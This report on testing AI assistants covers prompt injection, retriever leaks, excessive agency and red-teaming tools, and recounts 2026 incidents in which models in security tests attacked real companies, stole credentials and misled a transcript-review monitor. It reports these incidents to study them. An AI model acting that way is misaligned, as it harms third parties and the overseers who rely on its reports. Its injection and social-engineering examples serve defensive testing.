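Next, they tailor the attacks to the assistant. A general collection of attacks may be full of requests for weapons, but the fraudster wants refunds and addresses. What counts as a bad result also depends on the business. Most chatbots can quote a price harmlessly, but a car dealer's chatbot might commit the dealer to a sale by doing so.

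The testers pair each attack with a detector that checks whether the attack succeeded. If the attack is an email with instructions to issue a refund, the detector checks whether the assistant used the refund tool. This is more reliable than reading the assistant's reply, which might describe a refusal even though the assistant has already issued the refund.

They then send the attack by the route a real one would take. The fraudster's email goes to the support mailbox, where it passes through the same filters and formatting as any other message. If a filter deletes the white text before the model receives it, a direct test of the model would have exaggerated the danger.

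The testers also vary the wording and format of each attack, because a defence may recognise only the original attack. If the original works, OWASP AI Exchange gives little credit for blocking the variations, since doing so mostly stops people who are just playing around. The testers repeat every attack several times, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions that customers will get.

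The testers consider harmful content and data leakage next, when they judge how severe each successful attack was. Severity depends on what data leaked, what the assistant did, how offensive its reply was and whether a false statement could legally bind the retailer. If a reply contains dangerous information, the testers also consider how easily the user could have found it elsewhere.

The retailer then decides whether it can accept that harm, given how likely the attack is. The testers assume that attackers already know the attack, and anyone can email the support mailbox. Even a rare attack can be unacceptable if it would do enough damage. An alarm may make a successful attack tolerable. For example, if refunds take a day to leave the retailer's account and an employee reliably cancels suspicious ones within an hour, the fraudster gets nothing.

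Finally, the testers repeat the whole test before launch and at regular intervals, adding new attacks as they appear.

This procedure doesn't test for bias that occurs without an attacker, or for insults like the one to the customer whose parcel was late, because every test begins with an attack. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends sending ordinary requests to check that the defences haven't stopped the system from doing its job. The retailer could test for bias with little extra work by sending those requests under two sets of names, but the procedure doesn't require this.

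### When the model withholds a record it should never have received

The retailer's assistant uses a *retriever*, which searches the order records and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's input. Suppose a customer asks about her parcel, and the retriever returns a stranger's order along with hers. If the model mentions only her order, a tester who reads only the reply won't notice the retriever's mistake.

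Under OWASP AI Exchange's guidance, a system fails if its retriever returns another customer's record, even if the model doesn't repeat it, because the data has already left the protected area. Testers query the retriever directly from different customers' accounts and check that each account gets only the records it is entitled to.

A private record in the model's input is a risk even if no customer has learned anything from it, because only the model's own behaviour then keeps it private. A reworded question or hidden instruction might change that behaviour. Microsoft's red team advises assuming that a model will reveal any private information in its input. An access check in the retriever doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

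Testing the whole system therefore requires testing its parts separately. Testers should also delete a customer's record and check that the retriever can no longer find it, since a copy may remain in the search index.

### Agents with too much power

An agent's unwanted behaviour can become an unauthorised action. This is the danger of excessive agency, the third entry on OWASP's list. The retailer's assistant would have an unnecessary tool if it could change prices, unnecessary permissions if it could look up any customer's order, and too much independence if it could send £1,000 without anyone's approval. These faults are in the system around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

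OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the controls by bypassing the model and sending requests straight to the software that controls the tools. Suppose the assistant's prompt limits refunds to £50. The testers request a £500 refund directly from the refund software. If the software issues it, the limit exists only in the prompt, and an injected instruction could override it.

Human approval needs testing as well. An employee who approves 200 refunds a day may stop reading the requests, or hurry when the sender claims one is urgent. Testers should also try long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request in the first message may agree to it after ten.

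When the testers rank their findings, they consider how much the agent can do without approval and whether the damage is reversible. A mistaken refund, for example, is usually easier to reverse than the disclosure of someone's address. The testers also check whether the effects last into later sessions or spread to other agents.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had asked the models to attack something else, and no outsider had attacked the models themselves.

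Most of the exercises were *capture the flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, involving four Claude models and seven runs. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

In one incident, the invented company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained user data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version of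 Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident.

Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names Irregular as the testing partner. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when its Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another organisation's system. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Willison quotes a similar disclosure from OpenAI. Since Irregular ran tests for all four developers, these incidents are poor evidence of how often models in general behave this way.

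Two other cases had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to its report, which Willison quotes, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Some of these actions targeted real people, but the institute believes that none caused real harm.

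Penetration testers normally agree on which systems are in scope before they start, but none of Anthropic's prompts for the misconfigured tests stated the scope. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept its models off the internet.

### What Anthropic judged to be misaligned

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this as an explanation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

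The change rested partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence it saw. When the evidence more clearly showed that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given single pieces of evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

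Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

These experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations, because they measure whether new information changes what a model does. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

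Google gave a milder account of its incidents, saying that Gemini caused no harm and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. That may be correct, but Anthropic's first account was also reassuring, and it changed after closer study. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

### What each kind of test would have caught

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents from its July report. The table lists those results alongside other kinds of test.

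| Test or safeguard | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection test | No, because nobody had injected any instructions |
| Anthropic's tests of model behaviour before release | No, they gave no warning of misalignment this severe |
| Simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, built afterwards | Yes, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs |
| Check of the test environment's internet connections | Yes for the misconfigured tests, but not for the British one, where access was intended |
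| Filters against cyber misuse in released models | Yes, in all three incidents |
| Filter on risky actions in Anthropic's coding tool | Yes in two of the three |
| Later review of transcripts by another model | Yes in two of the three, but probably not for Mythos 5 |

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Its ability to resist injected instructions evidently didn't make it careful in carrying out its own task.

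The tests before release failed mainly because Anthropic had not thought to give a model a security exercise with no solution inside its boundaries and mixed signs of whether it was real. The tests had given one weak signal, a small decline after Anthropic removed some alignment training from Mythos 5. But the decline was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found the resulting version more usable. Anthropic now thinks removing the training was a mistake.

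The simulation detects the behaviour, but its designers already knew what to look for. Two newer models still took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers therefore can't easily tell how the same models would act on the real internet, a difficulty that a system test does not have.

The success of the cyber misuse filters is less impressive than it looks, because they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack, and would have ended the authorised exercise as well as the unauthorised one. Testers had switched them off for this reason. Anthropic wanted to measure what the model itself could do, which is safe only if the environment contains the model.

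More worryingly, the transcript review failed because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the reviewing model to treat everything as simulated. The reviewing model flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, compared with about 50 per cent when researchers removed that reasoning. Testing either model alone would miss this weakness, so testers would need to attack the monitor itself.

Checking the internet connections would have been the easiest way to prevent the incidents caused by misconfiguration. But it would not have revealed the recklessness, and the British test shows that similar behaviour can occur when the connection is intentional.

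### Why developers still test models alone

Defenders of model-level tests argue that a developer can't foresee every deployment. The company that trained the retailer's model may have thousands of other customers, and it can't test a refund tool that the retailer hasn't built yet. But it can measure how often the model produces abuse, follows hidden instructions or ignores limits, and every customer can use the results.

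Microsoft's red team, for example, tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, although the models' final stage of training had been only in English. Their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Anyone building a product for Spanish customers could use that finding, but it would not show whether their own product was secure.

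A fix in one product can also hide a weakness in the model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems by changing the standing instructions of its own chatbot, and was still working to correct them when training later models. A test of that chatbot might find little wrong, but a retailer that used the model with different instructions wouldn't benefit from the change.

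The case for testing the model alone is strongest when the developer releases its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. A criminal who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters. Sinha and colleagues, who otherwise favour testing whole systems, acknowledge that developers of such models face attackers with complete access and can't repair a weakness after release. Developers can publish a better version, but they can't recall the copies people already have. They therefore need to find out before release whether the model can, for example, explain how to make a nerve agent.

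These are good reasons for a developer to test the model, but the retailer still needs to test its own assistant. The retailer can use the developer's results to choose a model, then test that model with its own mailbox, order records and refund limits. It should repeat the relevant tests whenever it gives the assistant a new tool, even if the model hasn't changed, because an assistant that was reasonably safe when it could only answer questions might be dangerous once it has access to the refund account.

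## One evaluation service or many specialised ones

The retailer now needs abuse tests, paired complaints under different names, attack emails and checks on its refund software, and someone has to run them before every release. It could use one testing platform or several specialised suites, give the work to one team or two, and hire one outside assessor or a different one for each kind of risk. A company can mix these arrangements, for example by having two teams share a platform or one team use five tools, though people tend to argue about them as a single choice between merging and separating.

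### What the available tools test

Software is probably the easiest thing to merge. Each tool has its own settings, reports and way of describing an attack, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites the "cognitive overhead" of mastering many kinds of attack as a reason to automate the work. With one platform, the retailer would connect its assistant once and keep every transcript in one log. A tester who found a leaked address could then search that log for the hidden instruction that caused the leak.

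AI red teaming tools do different jobs. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compared 16 of them in November and found no single best one. It relied on the makers' own documents and ran no tests itself. It recommends choosing a tool based on what needs testing and who will run it.

garak sends ready-made attacks to a model or product. PyRIT, from Microsoft's red team, is for security staff who want to script attacks themselves, including long conversations in which one language model writes each message and another judges the reply and decides whether to go on. Promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration file, generates attacks with plug-ins and can run automatically whenever developers change a product. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents. AVISE is a newer framework from the University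 of Oulu, which Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, designed so that other researchers could add their own tests.

| Tool | Main use | How it judges replies | Main gap for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning with ready-made attacks | Mostly fixed rules, such as searches for certain words | Judges each reply separately, so it can't compare groups of customers |
| PyRIT | Scripted attacks over many messages | Mostly a language model, which gives a yes or no or a graded score | Staff have to write much of the test |
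| Promptfoo | Testing products and agents at each release | Automated grading | Belongs to OpenAI, whose models the retailer may want to compare with others |
| Inspect | General evaluations of models and agents | A scoring method that the evaluator chooses | Evaluators have to choose or build tests that suit the product |
| AVISE | Building and running security tests | A detector chosen for each test | Its creators have published only one test, with 25 jailbreak cases |

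None of these tools includes the retailer's refund policy, so the retailer would have to write its own paired complaints whichever one it chose. A platform can save it the work of sending the complaints and storing the replies.

### Scores that depend on the scanner

One argument for a single platform is that its scores would be comparable. Scores from different tools matched badly in an early comparison. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) ran four free tools on four models, with about 5,000 hostile prompts in total. The tools were garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval (which concentrates on computer code) and Giskard (which adapts its attacks to a description of the product).

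Garak reported a jailbreak success rate of 55 per cent on GPT-4o, compared with 49 per cent for CyberSecEval, 9 per cent for PyRIT and 8 per cent for Giskard. The tools used different attacks and detectors, so a company that tested one model with garak and another with Giskard would learn almost nothing about which model was harder to jailbreak.

Brokman and colleagues also labelled more than a thousand replies by hand to check the detectors. In the worst case, a tool misjudged 37 per cent of attacks. One detector missed a successful jailbreak because it searched for a name followed by a colon and the model had omitted the colon. Another treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, though the model had just offered to write unethical content. Language models made better detectors overall, but one identified half of a reply as harmful and still passed the reply because the other half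 was a refusal.

The researchers advised large companies with many uses for language models to choose a broad, ready-made suite such as garak, and firms with a single product to choose a tool they could adapt, such as PyRIT or Giskard. The retailer would be in the second group. The tools have changed a great deal since 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date.

Scores from a shared platform depend on the detectors it uses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran garak on three newer models, then rescored the same replies with different detectors. The old and new detectors disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. A shared platform therefore makes scores comparable only while everyone uses the same detectors, and even then the scores can all be wrong in the same direction.

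### Four services against the same applications

A fairer comparison would give every tool the same targets and independently judge which attacks worked. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the services PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode in this way. They set up ten real open-source applications, including an online shop, a banking assistant and an email agent, and wrote 46 attack scenarios for them. In one, a seller plants text in a product review to make a shopping agent email him a customer's order history.

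Each service attacked each scenario three times. A separate program, called an *oracle*, then checked the application's records for evidence of harm. In one banking test, a note on an invoice led the assistant to choose the attacker as payee, but the assistant asked the user to confirm and the test ended there. No money had moved, so the oracle counted the attack as a failure. A detector that read only the conversation might have counted it as a success.

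Some attacks needed several messages. In a workplace chat, Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee and asked an agent for a confidential memo about a merger. When the agent refused, Promptfoo falsely claimed that the project lead had approved the request. The agent accepted this without checking, got the memo from a second agent, and posted its contents to the group.

The four services each succeeded in 21 to 25 per cent of their runs. PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15 of the 46 scenarios at least once, Promptfoo broke 14 and DeepTeam broke 12. At least one service broke 18 of the scenarios, and all four broke the same 12.

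PyRIT alone broke 15 scenarios. Adding Dreadnode brings the total to 17, and then adding Promptfoo brings it to 18, while DeepTeam adds none. This small gain may exaggerate the benefit of variety. Four scenarios were each broken by only one service, in only one of its three runs. Using four services also means twelve attempts at each scenario instead of three, so PyRIT might have broken some of the extra scenarios itself with nine more attempts. Zhou and colleagues could check this by running each service twelve times.

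The four services may have had similar results because they all used GPT models as attackers. A company that buys four tools may therefore be paying to run much the same attacker in each. The researchers chose GPT models because some newer models may decline to write attacks.

Extra runs add little to computing costs. PyRIT's use of language models cost roughly half a cent to two cents a run, and less than $3 for the whole experiment. The four services took about 17 hours in total, not counting resetting the applications. The main expense of using several tools is probably the staff time needed to connect them and read their reports.

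All 46 scenarios concern confidential information or unauthorised actions. The study provides good evidence that these four services overlap as security tests, but none on whether any of them can replace a test for abuse or bias.

### Estimating what two suites missed

Overlap between two suites can also help the retailer estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They mark and release some fish, then catch more later and see how many have marks.

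Suppose suite A finds 40 flaws in the retailer's assistant, suite B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30 per cent. If B finds 30 per cent of all flaws, then its 30 flaws are 30 per cent of the total, which must be about 100:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The suites found 58 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not A found it. That assumption fails when the suites are similar. Suppose the assistant has 50 flaws that a single email can reveal and 50 that appear only after a long conversation, and both suites send only single emails. Each suite finds 40 of the 50 single-email flaws, and by chance 32 of these are the same. The formula gives an estimate of (40 × 40) / 32 = 50 flaws in total. The suites have found 48 different flaws, so the retailer concludes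 that only two are left, when there are actually 52.

The results from Zhou and colleagues show how this could happen. PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15 scenarios, and 13 of these were the same, so the formula gives about 17 breakable scenarios in total. The two services had already broken 17 between them, which would leave almost none to find. But Promptfoo broke another, and a better attacker might break some of the 28 that resisted all four services.

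A similar problem arose in software inspections, where people read documents to look for defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no capture-recapture model was accurate enough, and the estimates of the number of defects were substantially too low.

Suites that look for different things cause the opposite error. If A tests for abuse and B tests for stolen refunds, they might find only two flaws in common, and the formula would give 40 × 30 / 2 = 600. If they found none in common, it would give no answer. The retailer therefore can't use this method to compare a pure safety suite with a pure security suite, but it could compare two suites that look for leaked addresses in different ways.

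The testers also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. If A reports a hidden refund order and B reports a reworded version of it, counting them as two flaws makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture for a related problem, estimating how many of an agent's actions were missing from all of its logs. When the estimate used two logs of the system's activity, its 95 per cent interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what had changed by the end of the run, raised this to 269. The result comes from one experimental set-up and excludes 23 runs with faulty records, but the improvement is too large for those runs to explain.

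The retailer could apply the same idea by pairing its attack emails with something very different, such as an audit of refunds it has actually paid, but it would still need to treat the estimate with caution. In simulations where the logs lost one kind of action a fifth more often than the rest, Theodoro found that the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time. The interval was barely wider than usual, so an auditor could not have spotted the problem from the result.

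Theodoro's experiments are also relevant to the expected benefits of a single shared log. Security specialists have good ways to show that nobody altered a log, but these methods can't detect an entry that the system never wrote. If the retailer's safety and security tests both rely on one log that omits some refunds, both tests will miss them. The payment records are a useful check because they come from a different system.

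### A common runner with specialist tests

The retailer can use a common *runner* for tests supplied by specialists. The runner is a program that connects to the assistant, sends prompts, repeats each test and stores the results. With this arrangement, the retailer doesn't have to choose between one shallow platform and a collection of incompatible suites.

In AVISE, a connector handles communication with the system being tested. The framework sets up each test, runs it, evaluates the replies and writes a report. Whoever writes a test decides what to send and how to judge the replies, but must pass results between these four stages in an agreed format. Users can choose how many times to repeat a test.

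AVISE's first test covers only one jailbreak, which leaves much of the work to specialists. Lempinen and colleagues started from a published jailbreak in which the user pretends to want help preventing a crime. They chose 25 of its 560 variations, added a language model to adapt the messages to the conversation, and built a detector that was right 92 per cent of the time. All nine models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. These results are useful to anyone worried about this jailbreak, but a company that passed AVISE's one test today would still know very little about leaks or unfair refunds.

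Specialist detectors seem to be worth the effort. Erez and colleagues compared garak's fixed rules with a language model as judge, category by category. On attacks requesting malware, the rules were right for 21 per cent of replies and the language model for 95 per cent. On attacks designed to make a model repeat memorised text, the rules did better, with 88 per cent against 79 per cent. This makes sense, because it is easier to write a rule that matches a passage word for word than one that detects malicious code.

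Replacing a few of garak's detectors with the better one, where it helped most, raised overall accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent for an extra 15 cents a scan. Replacing more raised it to almost 89 per cent for $1.66. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than the best mixture. The researchers measured accuracy against another language model's verdicts, which may favour judges that resemble that model, though one researcher agreed with it on 93 per cent of 200 replies.

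The agreed format limits what testers can report. If the runner accepts only a pass or fail for each reply, nobody can use it to report that one group of customers gets fewer refunds. The retailer should choose a runner that can link the two versions of each complaint and accept a verdict on the whole set. The runner should also record the documents the assistant read and the tools it used, so that any tester can trace an insult back to hidden text.

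A fault in the runner can still affect every test. If the connector removes white text from emails before sending them, all the injection tests will appear to pass. The retailer could guard against this by occasionally sending a few attacks by hand to the real mailbox.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI divide the work

Microsoft is the best-documented example of a single internal team. RAISE's *How Microsoft Blends Safety and Security in AI Red Teaming*, the abstract of a talk by the company's head of AI safety red teaming, describes methods that combine security practice with "safety frameworks and perspectives". But Microsoft also has other red teams, and the AI team often works with colleagues elsewhere in the company to fix ordinary software flaws it finds.

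Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* also argues that many of the most serious failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate". For this reason, the company announced in July 2026 its External Red Team Alliance, which funds 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who can join its tests in areas that its own staff don't cover well.

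The laboratories have varied interests. The University of Washington's Sociotechnical Safety Lab received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did NYU's Alignment Research Group, which studies longer-term concerns about highly capable systems (NYU, 2026). If every laboratory received that amount, Microsoft spent $450,000. The funding is probably too small to change what any of them can do for long, and the alliance is too new to tell whether it finds flaws that the internal team would have missed.

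In this arrangement, one team plans the tests and sees all the results, as supporters of a single profession want, but it brings in people who know about particular harms, as supporters of separation want. The arrangement depends on the core team recognising what it doesn't know. A team with no Hindi speaker might not realise that its abuse tests miss an insult in Hindi, and so never ask for help.

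OpenAI's arrangement is harder to describe from outside. It has separate bounties for safety and security flaws, and sends reports from one to the other. But *Red teaming*, its guide for developers, uses the term for tests that look for "unsafe, insecure, or policy-violating behavior", which covers both. Neither fact shows how OpenAI's own testers divide their work, because the same people could read reports from both bounties, and the guide recommends a method to customers.

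A small retailer may have only two testers, so a single team is the obvious choice. Separate safety and security teams make more sense for a large developer with enough work to keep both busy all year, particularly if one needs chemists and the other needs network specialists. Someone then has to be responsible for tests that involve both safety and security, such as checking whether a hidden instruction can make the model insult a customer.

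### Who owns the testing tools

Sharing a platform also means depending on whoever controls it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, and by November Promptfoo was part of OpenAI. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools before the acquisition. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to keep developing the free version.

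Suppose the retailer uses Promptfoo to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from a competitor. OpenAI would gain if the test favoured its own model. There is no evidence that it does, and Promptfoo has promised to maintain its open-source suite. Because the code is public, a competitor could look for unfair tests. But the code contains only the tests that exist, so a competitor could not tell from it whether OpenAI's staff had put less effort into attacks that work especially well on OpenAI's models.

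Like Promptfoo, other evaluation projects are tied to organisations with their own interests. garak belongs to NVIDIA, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, and PyRIT belongs to Microsoft, which sells its own AI products. The security company CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Dreadnode. Inspect comes from a government institute, which has no models to sell but has its own priorities and has said that it will not focus on bias.

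The retailer can protect itself without giving up these tools. It can use Promptfoo to send attacks and a different program to judge the results, as Zhou and colleagues did. Before an important decision, it can also repeat a sample of the tests with a tool from another owner. Ownership hardly matters for routine checks of whether an update made the assistant worse, because the retailer is only comparing the assistant with an earlier version.

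### Government institutes, private auditors and specialists

An outside assessor has less reason than an internal team to approve a product that is late for launch. The difference depends on who pays the assessor, what it can see and whether it can publish its findings.

The British and American government institutes concentrate on the most capable models and on dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, so they are unlikely to examine a retailer's support assistant. They don't rely on developers for income, but they need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced partnerships with both institutes in May. Microsoft and the American centre were to develop shared data and procedures for assessing "safety, security, and robustness risks". Microsoft knows how its products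 fail, so its help should improve the tests, but it will also know the tests in advance, which could make a good result less convincing.

A private auditor will test whatever a client pays for, including the retailer's refund tool. But the client also chooses the auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may get less work. Prices are also hard to compare. Of the six commercial testing platforms that Agent Security Index lists, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which range from a free plan to $1,499 a month, with negotiated prices for larger customers.

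Using one private assessor for a whole industry is also risky because a single mistake in its test environment can affect every developer. Irregular, for example, was the testing partner for both Anthropic and Meta when misconfigured tests let their models reach real companies' systems. But as soon as one client discovers a problem, a shared assessor can warn the others, if its contracts allow this.

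Domain specialists have the narrowest scope. A doctor can judge whether advice about a medicine was dangerous, which a penetration tester or a government official may not be able to do. But the doctor probably can't work out how a hidden instruction reached the model. Specialists are therefore most useful when someone else runs the tests and sends them the replies that need their judgement.

Any of these assessors needs enough access to find the problem. The retailer's assessor needs a copy of the complete assistant, with its mailbox, retriever and refund tool, because a chat window alone isn't enough to check whether the retriever returns other customers' records. A developer may also need to let assessors test the model without its filters. Greater access means more confidential information to protect. The retailer could reduce the risk by using invented customer records, but a developer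 has no such substitute for an unreleased model.

Developers have good reasons to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but if they can suppress a report indefinitely, customers learn only about the audits that went well. A testing contract could let the assessor publish its methods and overall findings, but not working attacks, after a fixed period, say 90 days. Microsoft's gifts to universities come without conditions on the research, which should make publication easier than under an ordinary testing contract, though a laboratory that hopes for another gift might still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft.

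The contract must also settle who pays if a test does damage. An assessor's agent might break into the wrong company's systems, or issue real refunds while treating a live system as a copy. The retailer's permission doesn't cover its suppliers' systems. OpenAI similarly lets users of its red teaming service submit only what they own or have express authority to test. A report can also create legal risk. If a customer later sues, an audit may help show that the retailer followed good practice, but it will help the customer if it listed the flaw that caused the harm and nobody repaired it.

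### Audit duties in Washington and Illinois

Outside assessment is becoming an obligation for the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will probably start before they have a standard to audit against.

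Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The law resembles New York's RAISE Act, which requires such developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

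"Safety" is the prominent word in both the Accord, where it describes the internal teams, and the state laws, where it describes the frameworks and incidents. This leaves the ambiguity that Qi and colleagues warned about. An auditor could read "safety" as including a stolen model or a hijacked agent, or could leave both to the company's security department. The standards due in January could prevent this by listing safety and security as separate objectives.

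The auditors will also need tools, and three of the six companies own popular ones. An auditor who tested OpenAI with Promptfoo, Nvidia with garak or Meta with CyberSecEval would be using that company's own software. That may be acceptable if the auditor checks the results independently, but the auditor should disclose it.

None of these duties applies to the retailer. It may benefit if the developers publish their auditors' findings, but an audit of a model would not cover the retailer's refund tool.

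### Comparing joint and separate teams

Studies by Brokman and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues compared tools but did not measure how well different teams used them. The argument about joint and separate teams therefore rests mostly on examples, and an experiment could provide better evidence.

Researchers could take 20 assistants of similar size and plant the same mix of flaws in each: ten safety flaws, ten security flaws and five that involve both, such as a hidden instruction that produces an insult. They would randomly assign ten assistants to joint teams and ten to pairs of separate teams, and give each joint team or pair 30 working days per assistant. They could then count the planted flaws that the testers missed, without needing the overlap estimate.

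Comparing the teams by the number of flaws they find per day of work could be misleading. Suppose that, for the same money, the joint teams find an average of 15 planted flaws in each assistant (nine security, two safety and four involving both), while the separate teams find 14 (seven security, six safety and one involving both). A bank worried about hijacked agents would rightly prefer the joint teams. A company whose chatbot talks to distressed teenagers should probably choose the separate teams, because they find three times as many safety flaws, which occur without an attacker.

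The researchers should also record how long each flaw took to repair. Separate teams might find a leaked address quickly and then spend two weeks deciding who should fix it. A joint team might assign the repair to the right person the same day, which would help the victim of the leak more than finding one extra flaw would.
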